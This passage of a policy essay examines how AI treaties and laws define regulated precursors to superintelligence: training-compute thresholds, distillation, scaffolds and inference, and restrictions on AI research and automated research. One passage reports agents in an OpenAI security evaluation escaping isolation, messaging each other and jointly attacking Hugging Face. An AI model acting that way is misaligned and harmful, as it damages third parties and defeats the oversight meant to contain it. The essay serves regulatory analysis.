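These exclusions keep the bookkeeping manageable, but some have odd effects. If a company publishes its synthetic data, the computation used to generate it no longer counts towards the total, although the model learns just as much from the data. The Commission excludes this computation because developers may not be able to tell published synthetic data from anything else on the internet.

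The California law counts the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes together with the original training run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, which covers reinforcement learning but doesn't clearly cover writing the training data beforehand. Their definition also doesn't specify whether several runs on one model add up. A treaty should use the AI Act's word "cumulative" to make clear that they do. Otherwise the limit could apply to each training session rather than to the finished model.

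### Models made from other models

When one company modifies another's model, regulators have to decide whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it. The European Commission holds the modifier responsible if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes, because any changes a developer makes to its own model are part of that model's lifecycle.

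The Commission chose a fraction to treat large and small models alike, because training a large model on the same extra data takes more computation. It admits that few modifications now reach a third.

The Commission's threshold of a third of the original model's training compute looks too high to me. DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, by post-training V3. The difference between rough estimates of the two models' total training compute suggests that this took at most about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, around a fifth of V3's total. If another company had done the same work, the Commission's test would not have indicated that it was a new provider. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would probably have blocked the work.

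Distillation is harder to cover, because the new model can be small and cheap. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had a model with 235 billion weights answer the same questions with and without written-out reasoning, then trained smaller models on one set of answers or the other. The largest of these smaller models had 14 billion weights and, when trained on the reasoning, came within four or five percentage points of the original model on multiple-choice tests. On open-ended mathematics, it scored 75%, compared with 92% for the original model.

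Each student trained on 16 H100s, the most that anyone could own unmonitored under MIRI's draft. The general training set had 1.3 million examples. Even if each was 5,000 tokens long, the largest student needed only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the amount that would require approval. However, the students were existing models that another company had already trained on trillions of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could distil a capable model from scratch with so little compute.

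The European count of a model's training computation includes the computation used to train an earlier model if the developer copies that model's weights, but not if the developer trains the new model on the earlier one's answers. Including it in the second case would be difficult, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI that nearly every new model has learned from older ones.

As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act set a separate, lower threshold that also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to an article on JD Supra. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire training run used, so the rule would not have covered student models like those above. It also required the smaller model to have "similar capabilities" to the larger one, which somebody would have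 had to measure. The rule was probably dropped from the final act, which MultiState reports conforms to California's definition of a covered model. That definition has no distillation clause.

### Does training compute track the danger?

The case for using training compute begins with scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as developers train it with more computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, adds that developers can estimate compute before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on companies that can afford legal advice.

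Results from Boizard and colleagues support both sides. With the training method fixed, larger students scored steadily higher, rising from 22% to 75% on open-ended mathematics. But changing the method could matter as much as changing the size. A student with 3 billion weights trained on written-out reasoning slightly beat one with 14 billion trained on plain answers. On general multiple-choice questions, a student trained on plain answers used a fifth of the training compute to match a smaller student trained on reasoning. An inspector who knew only the FLOP count could have misjudged how the students compared in either case.

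Frontier models show the same problem, since a company's best model can rank below the one it replaced on training compute, the measure that the law uses. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large initial training run. The compute comparison is an inference because OpenAI doesn't publish its figures, and Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary.

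Erben and colleagues accept that the link between the compute used in a model's initial training run and its capability has weakened. They attribute this to models that reason for longer when answering, synthetic data, and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. The concession is significant because one of them, Lennart Heim, is a leading advocate of compute thresholds. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, but would use it only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models.

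Heim and Leonie Koessler had earlier defended compute thresholds as an "initial filter", in a paper that Scholefield and colleagues discuss. They would use the threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what happens to those models. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued that compute is a poor guide to risk because scaling laws are observed patterns with no guarantee of continuing. Critics like her want to combine several measures, such as data quality and model design. But Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure data quality and that a model's design is hard to quantify.

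I think Heim and Koessler are right about monitoring and Hooker is right about bans. Europe uses the threshold as a filter, and the law allows for mistakes in both directions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This could cover DeepSeek-R1 or a distilled model, if officials notice it.

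A ban on training can rely less on testing models, because a model can be tested only after the forbidden training has happened. Scher and colleagues therefore limit compute, although they would rather limit capabilities. They set the limit very low and let officials grant exceptions. This would make some harmless training illegal, and a clever enough method could still produce a dangerous model below the limit.

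### Regulating developers instead of models

If the size of a model is a poor guide, a law could instead regulate the company that develops it. Many safety duties suit a company better than a model, because a company has one security team and one policy on reporting accidents, however many models it trains. Such a rule would also cover a model like GPT-5 that took less compute to train than its predecessor, a small model distilled from a large one, and a model that the company uses only internally.

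Internal models matter most as precursors, since they may be helping to build their successors. European law does not clearly cover them. The AI Act applies once a developer places a model on the market, which the European Commission says includes internal use that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A laboratory could argue that a model that only helps its researchers is not essential to any product it sells.

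California and New York combine the two approaches. A developer's duties depend on its revenue, but only once it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A supermarket chain with large sales but no frontier model is therefore exempt. A university avoids the heavier duties, which lawmakers presumably wanted.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars while it had no product to sell. A company like that could train the most dangerous model in the world and still count as small. A threshold based on research spending would fix this, but it would lead to arguments about accounting. No test of company size would cover a secret government project, so a treaty against ASI still needs rules about models or chips.

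### Exempting narrow models

The European Commission doesn't count models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, even very large ones. Its examples, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, include models that transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. A model that generates songs can technically produce language, in the form of lyrics, but the Commission exempts it because it can't do much else.

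None of the Commission's examples involves proteins. AlphaFold clearly falls outside the definition because it predicts protein shapes and doesn't generate language. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is harder to classify. It took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and can write new proteins as strings of letters. The Commission counts computer code as text but doesn't say whether protein sequences count. ESM3 would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because designing proteins is a narrow set of tasks.

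Under Scher and colleagues' draft, training ESM3 would be illegal unless the Technical Body granted an exception and neither the United States nor China vetoed it. The American executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. The order therefore covered ESM3 because of the same narrowness that would exempt it from the EU's rules.

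The exemption is also hard to apply when a narrow product contains a general model. The bank's agent does one job, but the model inside it can probably still write essays and answer questions about chemistry. California's definition refers to models "designed for generality of output", which might let a developer argue that it did not intend its model to be general. The European wording depends on what the model can do, which is safer but raises the difficulties of testing for capabilities again.

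Even a truly narrow model can be an important precursor. A system that could only write and improve AI training code would have a good claim to the European exemption, yet it might do more to bring ASI closer than any chatbot would. A drafter worried about ASI should therefore exempt models in named fields, such as weather and medical imaging, rather than all narrow models.

### Model weights as an export

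For a few months in 2025, the United States treated model weights as a controlled item, like advanced chips. In January, in the Biden administration's final week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the United States and a group of close allies had an exception. The rule did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best published one. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it considered too bureaucratic, and told officials not to enforce it.

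Exempting published weights was sensible, since nobody can stop the export of a file that is already on the internet. But it gave foreign developers some control over which models the American rule covered. If a Chinese company had published a model better than an American company's closed one, the closed model's weights would no longer have needed a licence.

Weights are much harder to stop at a border than chips. A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each fits on a pocket-sized drive. A licence requirement mainly affects companies that intend to obey it, for instance when they decide which foreign data centres may hold their models and how well to guard them. That could still have helped against theft, but it would have done little about distillation, because a foreign customer who bought millions of answers from an American model to train another model would not have been exporting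 its weights.

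## Deciding whether scaffolding and inference count

Export licences and training thresholds apply to a model's weights. The bank can make its repair agent much better without changing the weights, by rewriting the scaffold around the model or letting the model work for longer. A drafter has to decide whether such an improvement creates a new precursor, and most drafts leave this unclear.

### How a scaffold works

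A language model only turns text into more text. The bank's scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a report of the fault and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a test. The model's output may include a request for one of these tools in a format that the scaffold recognises. If the request is to open a file, the scaffold opens it, adds its contents to the record of the job and sends the whole record back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

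Because the weights stay fixed, nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the scaffold sends back. In a long job, the record of the work outgrows what the model can process at once. A crude scaffold then drops the oldest part. A better one has the model summarise the record and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Many scaffolds also let the model save notes to a file and reopen them later.

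A scaffold can also run the same job many times and keep the best result. If the model has a probability p of repairing a fault on each attempt, the chance of at least one good repair in N attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten attempts, 92% with 50 and more than 99% with 100. These figures assume that the bank's tests can identify a good repair and that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic. Without a reliable test, the scaffold can pick the most common answer, but this only helps if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

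Finally, a scaffold can run several copies of the model at once. One copy might divide up the job, several others might each repair one part, and another might review the results. The scaffold passes messages between them.

Scaffolding is ordinary software, so an inspector would have no factory to visit or shipment to count. A competent programmer can write the basic loop in an afternoon, and anyone can copy a good scaffold that has been published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers of a 2025 contest for solving AI puzzles made every winning entry open source.

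### How much a scaffold adds

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, including scaffolds and some light fine-tuning. They estimated that most of these produced the same gain as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. The models they studied are long obsolete, but measuring improvements by the equivalent increase in training compute is still useful for choosing a safety margin.

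A much newer comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which testers usually call harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long records. In the table, "reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

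| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
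| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished in less than a third of the time.

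OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI sells both features, so it has a commercial reason to recommend them, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports the finding.

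The Provider Adapter could fairly be said to have removed a handicap rather than added an ability, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and human players can remember their last move too. But that distinction doesn't help a regulator much. An official who had tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have recorded 62.7% for weights that could score nearly 100%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's score in one harness with Sol's in the other, so a law that relied on a benchmark score would have to specify the scaffold as well. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, so the same scaffold might add much less elsewhere.

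More elaborate scaffolds have raised scores considerably on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% by itself, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold that repeatedly proposes and evaluates solutions, a method outlined in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That system scored 54% at $30 a puzzle, a verified result that Longterm Wiki republishes. At the time, the best commercial model without such a scaffold scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. In February 2026 Johan Land reached 72.9% with a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

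These leads tend to be short. GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's system passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 at around the same time. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that score at 53% or lower. Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken agents that two developers had built around earlier models. A good scaffold can therefore give its owner some of the next model's ability a few months before that model arrives.

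Some scaffolds add very little. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tested the commercial coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex in early 2026 and found no clear advantage over its own simpler ones. A scaffold seems to help most when it fixes a specific weakness, such as lost memory, or when a program can check the answers. That makes its value hard to predict for a task nobody has tried.

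Astra can also write parts of its own scaffold. In a third ARC Prize set-up, which let Astra run code, it built a set of tools for each game. For one maze game it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A law that regulated the people who supply scaffolds would not cover the tools a model writes for itself while it works.

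### Replacing training with inference

Game-playing programs showed long ago that computation during use can make up for a weaker player. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second using hand-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, but its neural network was far weaker alone than when it searched through possible moves before each turn. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces this history and distinguishes two ways for a language model to use more computation: working longer on one attempt or making many separate attempts.

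In both cases, each tenfold increase in computation tends to add roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on the first ARC test at $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000. But according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time grows. Repeated attempts also don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving.

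Within those limits, a developer can train a smaller model and use more compute to run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra inference, but it gives no measurement of this hundredfold saving. The true saving must depend on the task, because repeated attempts help much more when a program can pick out the good ones.

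Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the model will do. By the formula in the last section, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the 100 attempts at a repair in that section's example take only 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The bank would have to repair 45 million faults this way before inference used as much computation as training. A company that answers billions of questions a day can't afford to make every answer a hundred times more expensive, so it has good reason to spend more on training. Someone with a single valuable or dangerous task can easily afford the extra inference.

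A training threshold can't capture any of this, because counting ends before anyone uses the model. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging approach all ignore inference. The European Commission does count inference used to generate a model's private training data, but not the inference the bank's agent runs each night.

Test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights to fit each puzzle before answering, is a borderline case. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system that built on this method. An engineer would probably regard test-time training as part of using the model, but under Scher and colleagues' draft it counts as a training run because it changes the weights. The contest limited computing so tightly that the winner's run was almost certainly too small to need approval. But a system that kept learning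 for months while in use could pass the approval threshold without anyone deciding to start a training run.

### One new scaffold under three drafts

Suppose the bank keeps its model but replaces the scaffold. The new scaffold compacts long records, tries each repair 100 times and divides the work between several copies of the model. The agent now finds many more security flaws in software, including other people's software.

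Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the bank has done nothing that needs permission. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes any that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Inspectors at a monitored data centre would check that the chips were running an existing model and not training a new one, and the bank would pass. Only the ban on ASI itself clearly covers the new agent, because the draft defines AI as a "computational system", which can include a scaffold.

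They left inference alone for practical reasons. Checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and in August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for that work to bring ASI much closer. But they list a future innovation that makes much better use of inference among the major risks to the agreement, and they cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that large training runs may become less important.

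ControlAI gives nearly the opposite answer. Its bill defines an AI system by its behaviour, as one that can adapt in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That definition doesn't depend on the system's weights or training, so it can cover a model and its scaffold together. Since a precursor skill is a capability of a system, a scaffold that makes the agent better at breaking into networks can count as a material improvement. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to the bank, because the power extends to anyone who operates a system with a dangerous skill.

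This is closer to the real danger, but the bill's precautions don't fit it well. The precautions the Home Secretary must prescribe mostly concern training, and a bank that only writes scaffolds has no training data to filter. It could follow every prescribed precaution and still face the presumption that its improvement created a substantial risk. The bank could reply that the new scaffold makes a new system, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. The bill should specify that the system is compared with the best one previously built on the same model.

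The EU AI Act separates models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The 10²⁵ threshold applies to the model's training compute, which a new scaffold doesn't change. For the same reason, the bank doesn't become the provider of a new model under the Commission's test for modifications. Its agent is an AI system, but the Act's strictest rules for systems apply mainly to particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and repairing software isn't obviously one of them.

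European officials can consider scaffolding when they decide whether to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, because the criteria include the tools the model can access. However, that decision puts duties on the model's developer, who may not know about the bank's scaffold. Ansari cites the legal scholar Kontosis, who criticises the Act for leaving responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved.

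| Draft | What the main rules apply to | Effect of the bank's new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs and chip clusters | None, unless the result is ASI |
| ControlAI | AI systems and their skills | Possible offence by the bank if a listed skill improves materially |
| EU AI Act | Models by training compute, systems mainly by use | No new duties for the model; duties for the agent depend on its use |

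### What a drafter can do

One remedy is to test each model before release with the best scaffold available. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 commits signatories to adapt scaffolds, tools and inference compute during tests so that they don't underestimate a model. Astra's results show why this adaptation matters. However, such testing requires skilled testers with large budgets, and even they can use only the scaffolds that exist at the time. If a better one appears a year later, a published model will already be on thousands of computers.

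A drafter can add a safety margin to allow for future scaffolds. Suppose a legislature believes that a model without a scaffold becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and that adding a scaffold helps as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty, as in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. It should then set the threshold between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the European threshold, would exceed both figures. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ is within this range, but they chose it partly to leave room for better algorithms, and the same margin can't cover both kinds of improvement for long.

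Margins are harder to set for capability tests because the gain from scaffolding varies so much. A better scaffold added 36 points to Astra's score, 25 to Sol's and 23 to Gemini 3 Pro's, while METR found no clear gain from the scaffolds it tried. A margin wide enough to cover the larger gains would make a regulator treat many harmless models as dangerous.

#### Limiting inference

Governments could also limit how much inference a system performs. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any model's output, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The chips would help enforce these limits. With metered inference, for example, a chip would perform a licensed amount of work and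 then stop until it received a new licence, so an authority could switch a model off by withholding one.

The cap on total computation would do little to limit inference, since a hundred attempts at a repair add almost nothing to the computation used in training. The cap on speed matters more, because it limits how fast a system can run and how many copies can work together. But it is set very high, at the 2023 executive order's threshold for clusters, which is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. If a model uses a trillion weights for each token and each copy generates 50 tokens a second, the cap would allow a million copies.

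Much smaller groups can do harm. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Testing one copy would have revealed little about what so many could do together, and under a rule that grouped copies into one system only if they were officially connected, they would have counted as about 1,200 separate systems.

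On the same assumptions, 1,200 copies need about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of Aguirre's reporting threshold. A government could lower the cap far enough to prevent such a group, but about 120 H100s can reach that speed, and many ordinary commercial services would exceed it. Most inference is harmless, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use to inference as early as 2019–2021.

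Aguirre also concedes that faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the cap, that better algorithms might require a lower one, and that people would object to the surveillance. A further problem is that a limit on inference restricts brute-force methods, such as making thousands of attempts, much more than it restricts good design. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the scaffolds that raised the scores of Astra and Sol also reduced the number of tokens they used, so a limit on inference would not have prevented either improvement.

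#### Regulating deployments

The remaining option is to regulate the company that runs the model for customers. That company can see which accounts send requests, which tools an agent uses and how many copies are running. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and rates how close the technology for each is to being ready.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
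| In commercial use | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, identifying account holders, limiting the rate of requests, restricting an agent's tools, suspending a deployment |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Using secure hardware to prove which model produced an output |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Producing a mathematical proof that an output came from a given model, without revealing its weights |
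| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy that each request uses |

Ansari classes fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as in commercial use because a major provider already sells the underlying technology, which may still fall short of what a regulator needs. Rate limits, for example, exist to manage demand. He finds no mechanism adequate against a capable government that runs its own models, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in refusals by fine-tuning it. A second expert independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two, so some of his ratings may be generous.

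Monitoring inference is also more intrusive than monitoring training. A cloud company might have a few dozen customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and it can ask each of them what they are doing. But it may receive millions of small inference requests an hour, many of them from other programs, and those requests can contain medical questions or trade secrets. A rule could avoid some of this intrusion by requiring companies to record how many copies of a model are running, which tools they use and how agents are connected, and to read the requests only when those records look suspicious.

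The right combination depends on who holds the weights. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can control which scaffolds people put around it, so the law has to rely on testing before publication and a generous margin for scaffolds that nobody has written yet. A company that keeps its weights private can run the model under supervision and withdraw it if a customer's new scaffold proves dangerous. Such a company could reasonably be allowed to release a model with a smaller margin if it monitors groups of agents as well as individual ones, including the agents it runs in its own tests.

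## Deciding whether research and automated AI research count

Because better algorithms can raise capability without more chips or larger training runs, some drafters treat knowledge itself as a precursor.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, home computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those machines. Second, progress might jump suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors can anticipate steady progress but might have no warning of a jump. Third, somebody may find a way to build AI that needs far less computation than training large neural networks does.

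*The Closing Window* (2026) likewise concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", and it names four kinds. One is better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the computation required. Another is decentralised training that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, along with methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. The other two are better ways of making AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues include chip efficiency because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

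Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

A Research Controls division within the Technical Body would classify each restricted research activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that it could continue under monitoring. The article doesn't assign any topic to either class, so a scientist who read it might learn that her field was restricted but not whether she could continue her work. A prohibition would also apply to anyone who funded, hosted, taught or published the work.

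The draft controls the use of new methods separately. A training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an AI Technique Whitelist. The developer must submit all its code and data beforehand, and inspectors check the code against the list. This is much easier to apply than the research ban, which has to cover discoveries that nobody has made yet. The whitelist contains only known techniques, so an inspector who finds an unfamiliar one doesn't have to decide whether it is dangerous.

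The whitelist could also help expose secret research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that people who made a discovery with a few hidden chips would want to exploit it on a large monitored cluster, where inspectors could find the new method in their code. But the whitelist doesn't apply to smaller runs, and inspectors can't check a data centre they don't know about.

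Article VIII leaves it unclear whether research on scaffolding is banned. The commentary on the article says that the ban must cover advances in the algorithms used for inference, but the article's first category mentions only training methods. Someone prosecuted on the basis of the commentary for inventing a much better scaffold could therefore cite the article in their defence.

### The version published with the book

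The treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It has the same two classes, which it calls controlled and banned, but it restricts more. It covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, without the qualifiers "significantly" or "dramatically". It also restricts training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Read literally, that last category includes a logician's work on a theorem-proving program with hand-written rules. The article has no exemption for specific applications.

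This version would be easier for an inspector to apply, because nobody has to judge how large an improvement is, but it would also bring far more harmless work under supervision. The logician might only have to file reports, depending on how officials classified her work.

### Three projects near the boundary

Three invented projects show how the two versions differ.

| Project | Scher and colleagues' draft | Version published with the book |
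|---|---|---|
| An optimiser that cuts the cost of training by 30% | Unclear: depends on whether 30% is "dramatic" | Restricted |
| An interpretability tool that also speeds up training | Restricted if the effect on training is large enough | Restricted if it improves methods used for frontier models |
| A medical model with a new architecture | Exempt unless the design advances general abilities | Unclear: no exemption, but frontier models don't use the design |

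An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Five savings of 30% would together cut the computation needed for training to about a sixth (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). If officials allowed each one because it was small, they would permit the steady progress that worries Scher and colleagues. The whitelist would help, because nobody could use an optimiser in a larger run until officials had approved it.

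A project like this can be very small. In 2024 Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon, an optimiser they had tried out in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model to explain its outputs. Suppose a safety group builds a tool that shows which training examples taught a model to deceive. The tool also shows which examples taught it nothing, and a developer who removed those could train the next model in half the time. The group's good intentions wouldn't exempt it, because Article VIII depends on what the research would do. Controlled status would be sensible, since the group could keep using the tool under supervision. The draft also requires each state to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. But a group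 that expects to lose its project for reporting a faster training method has a good reason not to look for one.

The medical model is the hardest case because its designers may not know whether their architecture would work for anything else. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation. That is a specific application, so they could reasonably have claimed the exemption, yet the transformer is the invention that Scher and colleagues cite as a warning. The whitelist would again be a second check if the hospital needed a run above 10²² FLOP. The Technical Body may make exceptions for medical technology, but the draft doesn't specify whether these would allow a technique that isn't on the list.

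### The British test for automated research

ControlAI's bill does not restrict most human research. It bans automated AI research, from choosing hypotheses and writing training code to designing AI chips, when the AI systems would be "acting with material autonomy".

A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage.

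Many coding assistants already meet the first condition, since an assistant that suggests a better way to train a model has influenced the methods. Most cases would therefore depend on human approval, which the bill hardly describes. It doesn't require the person to understand the plan or spend a minimum amount of time on it, so a manager who approved forty plans in one morning would seem to meet the requirement. The bill also doesn't define "material stage".

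Suppose the bank's developer asks an agent to improve the repair model's training overnight. An agent that runs a list of fifty experiments approved by an engineer that evening probably isn't autonomous, but one that chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last probably is, even if the engineer reads every result in the morning. Developers will want to let the agent choose the experiments because that is more useful.

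### What the laboratories report

The bill applies only to work carried out in or directed from the United Kingdom. The two companies that have published the most relevant figures are American, but their reports show how the definition would work in practice.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure was for August, and Anthropic put the share for February at under 1%. A system that leads research surely influences its methods. But Anthropic counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and the percentage doesn't show whether the supervisors approved each stage in advance or checked the work afterwards. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much they had led.

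Other figures suggest that people still intervene often. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By June, human review of code Claude wrote had become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Under the British test, however, such a review might come too late, because the agent chooses the design before an engineer reads the code.

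OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If researchers approve the intern's methods as well as its tasks, the intern isn't materially autonomous.

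The bill prohibits working towards an objective, and OpenAI has announced a more ambitious one: it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A prosecutor would find that announcement more useful than any measurement of the intern. OpenAI could reply that people will still approve each stage in 2028, and the court would have to decide whether to believe it.

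The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic estimates a share of all its research, while OpenAI describes the tasks that one kind of system can complete. Both companies are measuring themselves, and both benefit if investors think they are ahead.

#### Whether research is speeding up

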